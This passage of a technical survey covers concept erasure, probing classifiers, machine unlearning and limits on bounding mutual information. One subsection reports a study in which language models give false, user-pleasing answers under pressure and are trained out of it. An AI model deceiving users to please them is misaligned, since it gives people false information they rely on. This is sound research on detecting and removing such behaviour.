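Obliviator and the autoencoder approximate the Gaussian kernel with a fixed number of random features, between 1,500 and 6,000 in Obliviator. If the penalty is zero, the groups have the same average for each feature, which is linear guardedness for those features only. A finite set of averages cannot determine a distribution, so the groups' distributions could still differ. The approximation may matter little in practice. When Simai and colleagues trained with the exact kernel under matched settings, the gap between task accuracy and concept accuracy changed by less than two points.

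The width of the kernel, $\sigma$, could be a bigger problem. Suppose the two groups' densities differ by a ripple with wavelength $\lambda$. A Gaussian kernel multiplies the ripple's contribution to the squared MMD by

$$\exp\big(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2\big)$$

This factor is 0.29 for a wavelength of four kernel widths, 0.007 for two and about three billionths for one. With a few thousand examples, sampling error would hide the last of these, although a probe sensitive to finer differences might detect the ripple. LEOPARD reduces this risk by summing five kernels with widths from one-eighth to twice the average distance between vectors. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge the limitation by assuming that the dependence between vector and concept is smooth.

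One of their experiments shows that one type of nonlinear probe can miss a concept that another type detects. They trained a single network with four hidden layers to erase the concept, without Obliviator's later steps. Neural-network probes then scored at chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which classifies a new example by its similarity to selected training examples, reached about 80%. When they condensed the vectors with Obliviator's second step, the same neural-network probes did about as well as the support vector machine. The concept had still been present before that step, but in a form that was hard for the neural-network probes to learn.

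Knowing how the vectors were changed can help an attacker too. Simai and colleagues used MiMiC, which shifts and rescales vectors so that the groups have the same averages and covariances, to steer a language model's internal states from toxic to non-toxic. Fresh probes recovered the original toxicity label with 71.3% accuracy from the changed states, compared with 86.8% from untouched ones. But MiMiC is invertible, and after the researchers undid the change, fresh probes reached 84.9%. An invertible change cannot lower the mutual information between the states and the label, so accuracy fell because the probes had difficulty using the toxicity information that was still there.

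### Developers' tests and outside tests

Most of the methods have been tested on Bias in Bios, the collection of biographies, using vectors from an unmodified BERT. In the versions of the dataset used here, always guessing "man" is right about 53.5% of the time. The table shows how accurately probes recovered gender and profession.

| Method | Tested by | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 99.4% | 80.0% |
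| FaRM | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD (cascaded), 150 dimensions | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD (cascaded), 50 dimensions | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 61% |
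| Autoencoder | Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each group. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's test, neural-network probes from scikit-learn predicted gender only about three points better than guessing after KRaM. Akbari and colleagues used a harder test, training a network with two hidden layers three times and a support vector machine with seven different settings, then reporting the highest of the ten accuracies. On the same kind of vectors, that accuracy was still 8 points above guessing after the best of the earlier methods, which included KRaM. It was 14 points above guessing on vectors from a BERT fine-tuned for the task.

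The two groups trained KRaM separately, so the probes may not explain the whole difference. But the difference is in the direction one would expect when a tester tries more probes and reports the best one.

Akbari and colleagues report better results for Obliviator, which brought the best of their ten probes close to chance on every dataset. They also tried random forests and a network with five hidden layers, and neither recovered more than the original ten probes. The network could not fit the training labels much better than chance. This is stronger evidence of erasure than failure on new data, because a flexible probe can usually memorise some labels. They point out that this check also depends on the choice of probe, since a flexible enough one could memorise almost any finite sample.

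Simai and colleagues then tested Obliviator with their own five-layer networks, whose accuracy at predicting gender still fell to about 56%. So Obliviator has survived at least one change of probe by researchers with an interest in finding remaining gender information. However, five-layer networks are not very different from the probes its developers had tried.

LEOPARD's results depend on the data and on how many dimensions it keeps. On GloVe word vectors, probes could still predict which of two genders a word was associated with 51.8% of the time after cascaded LEOPARD. On tweets, they predicted race with about 57% accuracy, even though LEOPARD kept only 15 dimensions. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain that a projection is linear, which limits how well it can remove a nonlinearly encoded concept. They also found that the concept becomes steadily easier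 to recover as LEOPARD keeps more dimensions. High probe accuracy in one setting therefore does not contradict near-chance accuracy in another, and a report of either should state the dataset and the number of dimensions kept.

The choice of score can also change the ranking. Saillenfest and Lemberger also report minimum description length, which measures how hard it is to predict the concept with a probe, so a higher value suggests better erasure. On the biographies, FaRM has the highest value, 236.9 kilobits, compared with 193.5 for LEOPARD with 50 dimensions. FaRM erases gender better than LEOPARD by this measure, although it does worse by accuracy.

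Simai and colleagues report that, after erasure with their own method, probes predict gender with accuracies of about 56% on BERT's vectors, 57% on DeepSeek's, 58% on GPT-2's and 63% on LLaMA's. Guessing would be right 53.7% of the time, so the LLaMA result is about nine points higher. Their main comparison uses the best of three training runs of a neural-network probe, which makes the test stricter but does not rule out the failure that Akbari and colleagues found, where all the neural networks scored at chance and a support vector machine did not. Simai and colleagues report further probes and a statistical test of dependence separately. They also trained each eraser five times and reported the run with the best overall balance of task accuracy and leakage, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

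### What complete erasure costs

Erasure must lose some useful information if the concept is a function of what the engineer wants to keep. Suppose that four professions are equally common, two of them are in health care, and the engineer wants to keep a person's profession but erase whether the person works in health care. If the erased vector is independent of the sector, a classifier that uses only this vector will predict a profession in the right sector half of the time. Predictions in the wrong sector are always incorrect, so the classifier's accuracy cannot exceed 50%, whichever eraser the engineer uses.

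Independence lowers accuracy less when the concept and the task label overlap only partly. In the earlier example, 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses. Independence forces a classifier to label the same share $s$ of women and of men as nurses. It then misclassifies at least $|0.8-s|$ of the women and $|s-0.2|$ of the men. These two error rates sum to at least 0.6, so with equal numbers of women and men, the best possible accuracy is 70%.

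Simai and colleagues varied the overlap in a simulation. They generated vectors from three independent random numbers and a four-valued concept, the quartile of a score that mixed the first number with noise. As they reduced the noise, their autoencoder kept probes for the concept at chance and preserved the second and third numbers almost perfectly, but it gradually lost the first. With no noise, the concept is the first number's quartile, which explains 86% of that number's variance, so a code independent of the concept could explain at most the other 14%.

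Akbari and colleagues found a similar pattern in real tweets. They varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English, with the opposite share among sad tweets, and measured sentiment accuracy as Obliviator removed information about race.

| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Before erasure | Race accuracy at 75% | Race accuracy at 65% | Race accuracy at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
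| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

When race and sentiment were unrelated, nearly complete erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point, but with an 80% share it lowered accuracy by almost 15 points. The researchers attribute the larger drop to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the dependence between the vector and the concept. The overlap between race and sentiment is another reason, and a larger sample would not remove it.

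If the vectors still predicted sentiment, completely erasing the concept from the skewed tweets would still let it leak among tweets with the same sentiment. He and colleagues proved that this leak is unavoidable. The accuracies in this section do not measure it, because none of the probes also received the task label.

The last part of the erasure also takes the most computing time. On BERT's biography vectors, Obliviator, run without profession labels, took 22 seconds to lower gender-prediction accuracy from 99.4% to 70%. Lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds, two-thirds of the total.

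How much profession accuracy a method loses also depends on the model that produced the vectors. With profession labels available, Akbari and colleagues erased gender from DeepSeek's vectors with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. They suggest that the loss with other models comes from how those models entangle gender and profession, and not necessarily from a real-world link between the two. Simai and colleagues' results support part of this. On BERT's vectors, their autoencoder kept profession accuracy 13 points higher than Obliviator did at the same gender accuracy, so at least that much of Obliviator's loss was avoidable. But gender and profession are correlated in the biographies themselves, so some loss is unavoidable whichever model produces the vectors.

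## When does a successful probe not show that the concept survived?

When a probe beats guessing on new data, the representation contains information about the concept. But testers usually want to know something more specific, such as whether an erasure missed part of its target, or whether a model still holds what it learned from data it was meant to forget. A probe can succeed even when neither is true, because it may have learned the task from its own training labels or may be using features that are merely correlated with the concept. The input may also reveal the concept so plainly that any competent model would represent it.

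### Probes that learn the task themselves

Suppose a representation gives every word an arbitrary serial number. A flexible probe could learn from its training labels that number 512, "table", is a noun, and then classify "table" correctly whenever it appeared in the test. The knowledge of grammar would come from the probe's labels rather than the representation.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The tester trains a second probe of the same kind to predict a nonsense property, such as a tag drawn at random for each word in the vocabulary. No network could have learned these tags, so the second probe's accuracy shows how much such a probe can memorise. The tester then subtracts it:

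$$\mathrm{Acc}(\text{real property}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{nonsense property})$$

Hewitt and Liang call this gap selectivity, as Canby, Davies and colleagues note in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), which uses the word for something else.

A small gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones does not show that a concept is gone. A probe that memorises every word would do well on both, so the gap would be close to zero, yet anyone with the vectors and some labels could recover the part of speech. Control tasks are unnecessary when the test items have nothing in common with the training items that a probe could memorise. In a collection of biographies with one per person, for example, no probe could predict random labels for new people better than chance. The control is useful when testers score a probe on its own training labels, as Akbari and colleagues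 did with Obliviator. If their probe had fitted the gender labels, only a comparison with random labels could have shown whether it was memorising them.

### Subtracting what a correlated feature reveals

In the running example, 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. A vector that stores only profession carries 0.28 bits of information about gender and lets a probe predict gender with 80% accuracy. An engineer who sees this score may wrongly conclude that the vector also has a gender dimension.

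Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes this kind of false alarm. The tester chooses a baseline $B$, here the profession label, and trains one probe on $B$ together with the representation $X$. A second probe receives $B$ and a row of zeros instead of $X$. The result is the difference in performance:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;X]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

With log loss as the score, this estimates the V-information that $X$ adds to $B$:

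$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Z \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid B, X)$$

For the vector that stores only profession, the difference is zero.

An older approach probes $X$ and $B$ separately and subtracts $B$'s score from $X$'s, but this can miss information that $X$ contributes only in combination with $B$. Suppose $X$ is a single bit that records whether a person's gender is the less common one in their profession. Alone, this bit carries no information about gender, because it is 1 for 20% of women and 20% of men. Subtracting the separate scores therefore gives 0 − 0.28 = −0.28 bits. But profession and the bit together determine gender, so a conditional probe that can compute XOR finds 0.72 bits.

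The choice also changed a result in the first section. The figures given there for part-of-speech information in ELMo's two contextual layers, 0.20 and 0.16 bits, came from separate probes. With conditional probes, Hewitt and colleagues measured 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the input layer already supplied. Conditioning on the input layer also showed that part-of-speech information persists into deeper layers of RoBERTa, a later text encoder. Conditioning made no difference for named entities and sentiment.

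Conditional probing corrects only for features the tester includes in the baseline. If gender is also correlated with the hospital where someone works, and the vector stores the hospital, the probe can still succeed even when the vector has no gender dimension.

### Why a probe uses the wrong features

It seems natural that a probe would ignore profession if the representation had a gender dimension that predicted gender perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this is not always so. They call a dimension concept-causal if changing the concept in the input would change its value, and they treat all other dimensions as task features. Their proof makes three assumptions about a task label and a concept that each have two values:

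- The representation is disentangled, so it splits into task features $z_m$ and concept features $z_p$.
- A linear function of $z_p$ alone predicts the concept perfectly on the training data.
- On some of the training examples, a linear function of $z_m$ also predicts the concept perfectly.

The lemma concerns a max-margin probe, which is the linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. If the third assumption holds for the examples nearest the boundary of the best such probe that uses only $z_p$, then the max-margin probe trained on the whole representation gives the task features $z_m$ non-zero weight. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a little weight on $z_m$ to the first probe moves its boundary away from those examples, and that if the added weight is small enough, all other examples stay farther from the boundary than the nearest ones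 originally were.

An example with one dimension for profession and one for gender shows how large the effect can be:

| Group | Share of sample | Before (profession, gender) | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women nurses | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Men surgeons | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Women surgeons | 10% | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Men nurses | 10% | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The sign of the gender dimension gives everyone's gender, and a probe that uses only this dimension has a margin of 1. The examples nearest its boundary are female nurses and male surgeons, who can also be separated by profession. A probe that weights the gender and profession dimensions equally has a margin of about 1.41, the largest possible, so the max-margin probe relies on profession as much as on gender.

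The result depends on which examples lie near the boundary. If the gender dimension were 1 for all women and −1 for all men, all four groups would be equally near the boundary. Profession would then not separate the women from the men, and the max-margin probe would use gender alone. When the concept has a single dimension, the condition on the nearest examples is necessary as well as sufficient.

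### What this does to erasure

INLP deletes the direction that such a probe finds, so the probe's error affects what INLP removes. In the table, the profession value after one round is half the old profession value minus half the old gender value, so a classifier that used only profession now also depends on gender. It cannot tell women nurses from men surgeons, because both groups have the same vector. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, and no retrained classifier could do better. A second round deletes the only remaining direction.

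Kumar and colleagues prove the general version. If the first probe uses both concept and task features, the first projection mixes them, and later projections cannot undo this. If the probe uses only task features, the projection damages those and leaves the concept intact. Each further round also shrinks the vectors if the new probe's weights are not a combination of earlier ones and the vectors still extend in that new direction. Enough rounds can therefore destroy the whole representation.

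LEACE does not train a probe, but it can also mix the concept into the task features, as it did with gender and profession in the earlier nurse example.

One test of INLP started with classifiers trained on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so using the concept could not help them fit the training data. A good removal method should not change such a classifier. The test used RoBERTa on three datasets. Two contained tweets and followed Elazar and Goldberg's tests. In one, the task was to detect mentions and the concept was gender. In the other, the task was to predict sentiment and the concept was race. The third dataset was MultiNLI, where the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and the concept was the presence of words such as "never".

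They also varied κ, the share of examples whose task and concept labels agree. At κ = 0.5 the two labels are unrelated. On MultiNLI, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance at every value of κ except 0.5, and on both tweet datasets accuracy fell below 60%.

In a fourth, synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words, and the researchers lengthened the sentences that contained them so that length became the concept. They could then change a sentence's length and measure how the prediction changed. With κ = 0.8, by the time INLP had begun to lower accuracy, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the erasure. Some engineers stop erasing at the first drop in accuracy, which here would have made the classifier more dependent on the concept.

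These results also undermine amnesic probing, which would wrongly take the drop in accuracy as evidence that these classifiers had used the concept.

### A score for use, and a better floor than chance

Kumar and colleagues propose to measure whether a classifier uses the concept by testing it where the usual correlation breaks. In the nurse example, these cases are the women surgeons and men nurses. If $f$ is the classifier and $\mathrm{Acc}^{*}$ is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same cases, the spuriousness score is

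$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}^{f}(S_{\min})}{\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(S_{\min})}\,\right|$$

where $S_{\min}$ is the set of such cases. A classifier that is right on 60% of them, when a clean one is right on 80%, scores 0.25. To estimate the clean accuracy, the researchers train a classifier on examples that all have the same value of the concept. On the synthetic dataset, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the effect of actually changing the concept.

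The score measures use of the concept, so it can be zero even when the concept is easy to recover from the representation. It can also be positive for a classifier that does better than the clean classifier on these cases, because the formula ignores the direction of the difference.

By this score, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words in MultiNLI but did not eliminate it. It made no significant difference on the tweets, and it made some clean classifiers start to use the concept. The concept probe's accuracy could not have shown this. On MultiNLI, that accuracy stopped falling at a level that rose with κ. Kumar and colleagues point out that it would stay there even if the concept features were perfectly removed, because the task features still predict the concept. With κ = 0.8, for instance, a probe can reach 80% on a representation that encodes only the task label. But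 a probe can have the same accuracy on a representation that still has concept features, so a drop to this level does not certify removal.

The 80% accuracy is a false alarm only if it is taken as evidence that the erasure left concept features behind. It is still a problem for anyone who wants the vector to be independent of gender, wherever the information came from.

### How far the proofs reach

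Most probes are not max-margin classifiers. Under mild conditions, logistic regression approaches the max-margin solution on separable data if training continues indefinitely. The lemma does not cover probes trained with regularisation or early stopping, or on overlapping classes, but these probes can still rely on correlated features. When the concept features are noisy, using correlated features as well makes a probe more accurate, so training favours these features more strongly than in the lemma's setting.

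The proofs also assume a frozen encoder. This assumption matters little for INLP, which edits finished vectors, but more for adversarial training, which normally changes the encoder. For adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues analyse a single trainable linear layer on top of frozen features. They prove that there is a layer that keeps concept features and gives the task classifier a larger margin than the desired layer, with the same adversary accuracy. Under further assumptions, this layer also has a lower combined training loss than the desired one. The proof shows that such a layer exists, but only the experiments, which do not impose the proof's assumptions, suggest that training reaches a similar solution.

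### What a model that never saw the data would score

Chance can be the wrong baseline even when nothing is correlated with the concept. An image model never trained on aeroplanes will still represent pictures of aeroplanes and horses with different vectors, because it has learned about edges, colours and shapes from other pictures. A probe trained on labelled aeroplanes can use that difference to tell the two apart. The natural way to test whether a model has forgotten its aeroplane pictures is to compare it with a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without them.

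Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, measured this baseline in vertical federated learning, where several parties each hold part of every input and send their representations to a party that holds the labels. They trained linear probes to tell images of a forgotten class from all others. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the probe was right 83.3% of the time on the retrained reference, which had never seen the class (another of their tables gives 82.8%). Always answering "not the forgotten class" would be right 90% of the time on the full dataset, so they presumably balanced the two groups, which would put chance at 50% and the probe about 33 points above it.

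The researchers therefore use the forgetting gap, the probe's accuracy on the unlearned model minus its accuracy on the retrained reference. Boundary Unlearning, which shifts a classifier's decision boundaries, reduced output accuracy on the forgotten class to zero on both datasets below. The gap depends on the probe as well as the dataset:

| Dataset | Probe | Retrained reference | Boundary Unlearning | Gap |
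|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear | 83.3% | 88.1% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural network | 86.7% | 87.1% | 0.4 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Linear | 78.0% | 94.6% | 16.6 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Neural network | 80.8% | 92.6% | 11.8 |

The X-ray result is good evidence that the model retained something. On CIFAR-10, most of the gap measured with a linear probe disappears with a stronger one, and using the better probe for each model leaves a gap of 1.4 points. But on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the gap grows from 5.1 to 7.2 points with a stronger probe.

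The reference must also match the task. Its score ranged from 71.4% to 87.4%, depending on which of the ten CIFAR-10 classes the researchers left out. When they tested the forgetting of random individual pictures instead of a class, probes scored about 50% on every model, including the reference and models fine-tuned without any deliberate forgetting. Linear probes therefore cannot show whether a model has forgotten particular pictures.

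A gap near zero does not prove forgetting. One method had a gap of −0.8 on CIFAR-10, but it had badly damaged the representation, so its accuracy on the remaining classes was 24.1%, compared with 89.7% for the reference.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, report a more striking contrast. Four unlearning methods reduced output accuracy on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes to zero or 0.02%, but linear probes still identified 70–83% of the aeroplanes from the models' representations. The retrained reference scored 45.1%. These probes chose among all ten classes, so chance is about 10%, and the scores are not comparable with those of Yu and colleagues. The four unlearned models scored 25 to 38 points above the reference, which is much less than their 60 to 73 points above chance but still too large to dismiss. The paper gives only one probe score for retraining, so the normal variation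 between retrained models is unknown.

A fifth method, SCRUB, scored 46.0%, almost the same as the reference, and kept its accuracy on the other classes. Yong and colleagues also compared the representations using centered kernel alignment, which is 1 when two representations are the same up to rotation and scale. On the aeroplanes, retrained models had an average similarity of 0.80 to one another, but SCRUB's similarity to them was 0.52. A model can therefore match the reference on one probe while its representations differ in other ways. The lower similarity does not prove that the SCRUB model retains information about aeroplanes, because the difference could concern anything in the images.

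### When a probe should succeed

Sometimes a probe detects information that should not be erased. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) trained two language models to stop giving false answers under pressure. They asked each question in two contexts, one neutral and one with pressure, such as an instruction to please the user followed by the user's wrong guess. Their method, PACT, lowered the rate of deceptive answers under pressure from 66.6% to 1.0% in one model and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the other. Probes could still detect the pressuring context afterwards.

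The probes separate two kinds of input, and an honest model that processes its instructions would also represent the difference between them, so the probes' success does not show that deception survived. The proper baseline is such a model given the same prompts.

In this case, a failed probe might even be a bad sign. Another method in the study trained the models to answer as if the pressure were absent. It removed deception about as well as PACT did, but the models also began to ignore harmless instructions. They kept 2 of 30 secrets they were instructed to keep, compared with 27 and 28 before training and 28 and 25 with PACT.

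### Completeness and selectivity

Causal probing tries to resolve the ambiguity of a successful probe by editing the representation and observing how the model's answers change. Its conclusions depend on whether the edit changed the intended property and no others. Canby and colleagues measure these two requirements as completeness and selectivity. They edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which determines the verb's form. The edit was supposed to preserve the grammatical number of another noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys".

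They checked each edit with separate validation probes. To keep these from confusing the two nouns, the problem that Kumar and colleagues identified, they selected training sentences in which the two numbers were independent. For an edit meant to remove a property with $k$ values,

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat P, U)$$

where $\hat P$ is the validation probe's prediction after the edit, $U$ gives every value equal probability, and TV is total variation distance. For an edit meant to switch the property to another value, completeness is 1 minus the distance from a certain prediction of that value. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the prediction for the other property, rescaled so that the largest possible change gives 0. The researchers combine the two scores into a harmonic mean, which they call reliability.

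| Method, at its most reliable setting | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Remove | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Remove | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Switch, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switch, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

These scores are for BERT's last layer. With every method, stronger edits changed the target more completely, but past a certain strength they also damaged the other noun's number more. No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in the first nine layers, and AlterRep did best in the last three.

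AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the classifiers can't explain why the two methods differ in completeness. Canby and colleagues suggest that AlterRep's switching produces vectors like those of real sentences, while INLP's removal produces vectors that match no sentence, because every English subject is singular or plural. The validation probes were not trained on such vectors.

The low completeness of the removal methods may therefore overstate how much information about the concept survived. Suppose an edit replaces every vector with the same constant vector, and the validation probe assigns it a 90% probability of being plural. Completeness is then only 0.2, although the constant vector contains no information about number. A frozen probe suits the researchers' purpose because the rest of BERT stays frozen too. But testing whether the information is still there requires training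 a new probe on the edited vectors, and in this example the new probe would do no better than guessing.

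## Can mutual information be bounded against every possible decoder?

The strongest certificate would be an upper bound on the mutual information between a representation and a concept, because it would cover every decoder, meaning any method of guessing the concept from the representation. Engineers can obtain such a bound by restricting how much information the representation can carry, for example by adding noise. Estimating mutual information from samples of a continuous representation cannot provide a useful upper bound without assumptions about how the representation stores the concept.

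### What neural estimators return

The best-known neural estimator is MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains a network to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. A real pair is the vector of a biography together with that person's gender, and a shuffled pair combines the vector with the gender from another biography. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two kinds of pair. The network $f$ gives each pair a number, and training maximises the right-hand side of

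$$I(X;Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[f(x,z)\big] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{f(x,z)}\big]$$

The inequality holds for every bounded $f$, and the two sides are equal when $f$ is $\ln\big(p(z \mid x)/p(z)\big)$. A network that gives every pair the same number makes the right-hand side zero, so a result near zero may mean that the vector and gender are independent or that training found a poor $f$.

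McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, propose estimating two entropies from the log losses of trained models and subtracting one from the other. In general, the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. For a labelled concept, one entropy follows from the base rate and the other is estimated by a probe's log loss, so the difference is the same lower bound that a probe gives.

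Lower bounds are useful for training a representation to keep information. *CLOAK* (Yang and Ardakanian, 2025) alters motion sensor readings so that a company can still recognise what a person is doing but not attributes such as their age. It trains an encoder with InfoNCE, another lower bound, to retain information about the activity. If the bound rises, the representation contains at least that much information. Pushing the bound down doesn't prove that information has been removed, because the encoder may only have moved it to where the estimator can't find it, as can also happen with an adversary. Yang and Ardakanian report that an earlier system, which used estimated mutual information to separate private from public attributes, succeeded only partially.

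There is also a limit on how large a reliable lower bound can be. Suppose a method takes $N$ samples and, whatever the distribution, returns a number that is no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. McAllester and Stratos prove that for $N \ge 50$, this number is at most

$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

with probability at least 96% (a nat is 1.44 bits). For MINE, the reason is that a very rare pair can dominate the average of an exponential. If a type of shuffled pair has probability $1/N$, a sample of $N$ misses it at least a quarter of the time, so a method that promises 99% reliability must allow for it. Belghazi and colleagues had claimed that a manageable number of samples was enough for an accurate estimate, but McAllester and Stratos traced this to a misapplied inequality.

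For a two-valued concept, this theorem is not the main obstacle. With 50 samples, it allows a bound as high as 12.8 nats, or about 18 bits, and the concept has at most one bit. Rare pairs also cause little trouble, because the best $f$ for a balanced concept never exceeds $\ln 2$. The theorem matters more for showing that an erased vector is still useful. To prove that the erased vector keeps 100 bits of information about the original, a tester would need at least 90 trillion samples.

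### A concept in the twelfth decimal place

Certifying that a concept has been removed requires an upper bound on mutual information, which is hard to obtain because a continuous number can encode the concept in any of its infinitely many digits. Suppose a representation is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose twelfth decimal digit is even for women and odd for men. The mutual information between the number and gender is one bit, and a decoder that reads this digit is always right. But the first eleven digits are unrelated to gender, so a probe whose output changes smoothly will do no better than guessing. Sorting the numbers into 20 bins also fails to reveal gender. McAllester and Stratos note that the mutual information of continuous variables is the highest value that any binning gives, so each binning provides only a lower bound.

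A tester who suspected the twelfth digit could check it with a few dozen samples, but excluding every possible pattern at once is difficult. Suppose the interval is divided into a trillion equal cells, and a coin toss assigns each cell to women or men. The number then determines gender exactly. Yet there is about a 99.5% chance that 100,000 samples will all land in different cells, in which case their labels are independent coin tosses. A representation unrelated to gender produces the same kind of data.

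No method can use the sample to tell these two cases apart. A method whose upper limit is valid for every distribution must nearly always return one bit in the first case, and therefore also in the second, where the true value is zero. More samples don't help, because the cells could be even smaller. McAllester and Stratos's proof uses the same idea in the other direction, replacing a distribution with one that has less information but produces similar samples.

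Such a limit becomes possible if the tester assumes something about how the concept is stored. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, point out that mutual information ignores distance, so it can be large even when the data points differ very little. They replace it with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into another. Between the women's and men's numbers in the twelfth-digit example, this distance is about $10^{-12}$. It limits every decoder that is smooth enough, because if a decoder's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, its average outputs for women and men differ by at most $L$ times the distance. This limit is too loose to constrain a decoder that reads the twelfth digit, whose $L$ is around a trillion. However, Ozair and colleagues estimate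 their measure by training a network to maximise a difference in averages, so a low estimate may again mean only that the training went badly.

The problem remains even though computers store finitely many digits, because one BERT vector still has room for thousands of them. Very small traces also occur in practice. After LEACE, Sharma and Khattar's ridge regression recovered a concept from what they judged to be rounding error.

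A concept could also stay hidden even with unlimited samples. In a footnote to *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues remark that a representation could encode a concept cryptographically, like the intercepted messages in Xu and colleagues' example. For instance, a vector might contain a random serial number and one bit for the person's gender, which a secret-key cipher flips or leaves alone depending on the serial number. If the cipher is secure, no feasible decoder without the key does noticeably better than guessing, although the mutual information between the vector and gender is one bit.

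Belrose and colleagues suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. They conjecture that it is computationally infeasible to stop every nonlinear decoder without destroying the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the vectors are generated. This is a worst-case claim, and nothing obvious in ordinary training would lead a network to encrypt gender. But they leave open whether a network constrained during training to leave no linear trace of a concept would learn to store it in a completely nonlinear form.

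### Passing a test of independence

Researchers sometimes test for independence instead of estimating a bound on mutual information. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, adjust datasets to make classifiers trained on them fairer. Their method infers a hidden attribute, such as a student's resilience, which should be independent of sex and race. To check this, they treat a normalised mutual information below 0.001 as negligible and a chi-square p-value above 0.01 as showing no significant dependence. On three datasets, the average mutual information never exceeded 0.0005, and the average p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.86. They conclude that there is no detectable dependence, which is fair, but the same thresholds would not show that a concept had been removed.

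A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if the two variables are independent. It can be high because they are independent or because the sample is small. Suppose an attribute with two equally common values predicts a balanced concept with 60% accuracy. With 100 records, the p-value will be above 0.01 about 72% of the time and above the usual threshold of 0.05 about 48% of the time. If a p-value above the threshold is taken as evidence of independence, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 therefore makes the test more lenient.

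The two tests also overlap, because for weak dependence the chi-square statistic is roughly $2N$ times the estimated mutual information in nats. In the smallest dataset that Zheng and colleagues used, which has 6,130 records, a mutual information of 0.001 bits would give a statistic of about 8.5. For a three-valued attribute and two sexes, the p-value would be about 0.014, so an attribute just under the first threshold would also pass the second.

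The average can also be low even when a few people are completely exposed. If one value of the attribute occurred in 0.1% of records, all of them women's, it would add only about 0.001 bits to the mutual information, but it would reveal the sex of everyone who had it.

### Codes with few values

A tester can get a real upper limit if the representation takes only a few different values. Stefani, Huber and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, construct intervals for this case that make no assumptions about the distribution or the sample size. Suppose the representation has $M_x$ possible values and the concept $M_z$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the absolute differences between the true joint probabilities and those observed in $n$ independent samples add up to no more than

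$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{2^{M_x M_z}-2}{\alpha}}$$

Stefani and colleagues then work out how far the mutual information can change when the probabilities change by this much.

For a two-valued code, a two-valued concept and 100,000 samples, $\epsilon$ is 0.011 and the 95% interval extends 0.15 bits on either side of the estimate. Even if the sample shows no dependence, the upper limit of 0.15 bits would allow a decoder to be right about 72% of the time. The interval is wide because it allows for the worst case. In one of the paper's examples, the interval is 0.30 bits wide, while a refined version that uses the observed probabilities is 0.034 bits wide and the narrowest possible interval is about 0.012 bits wide.

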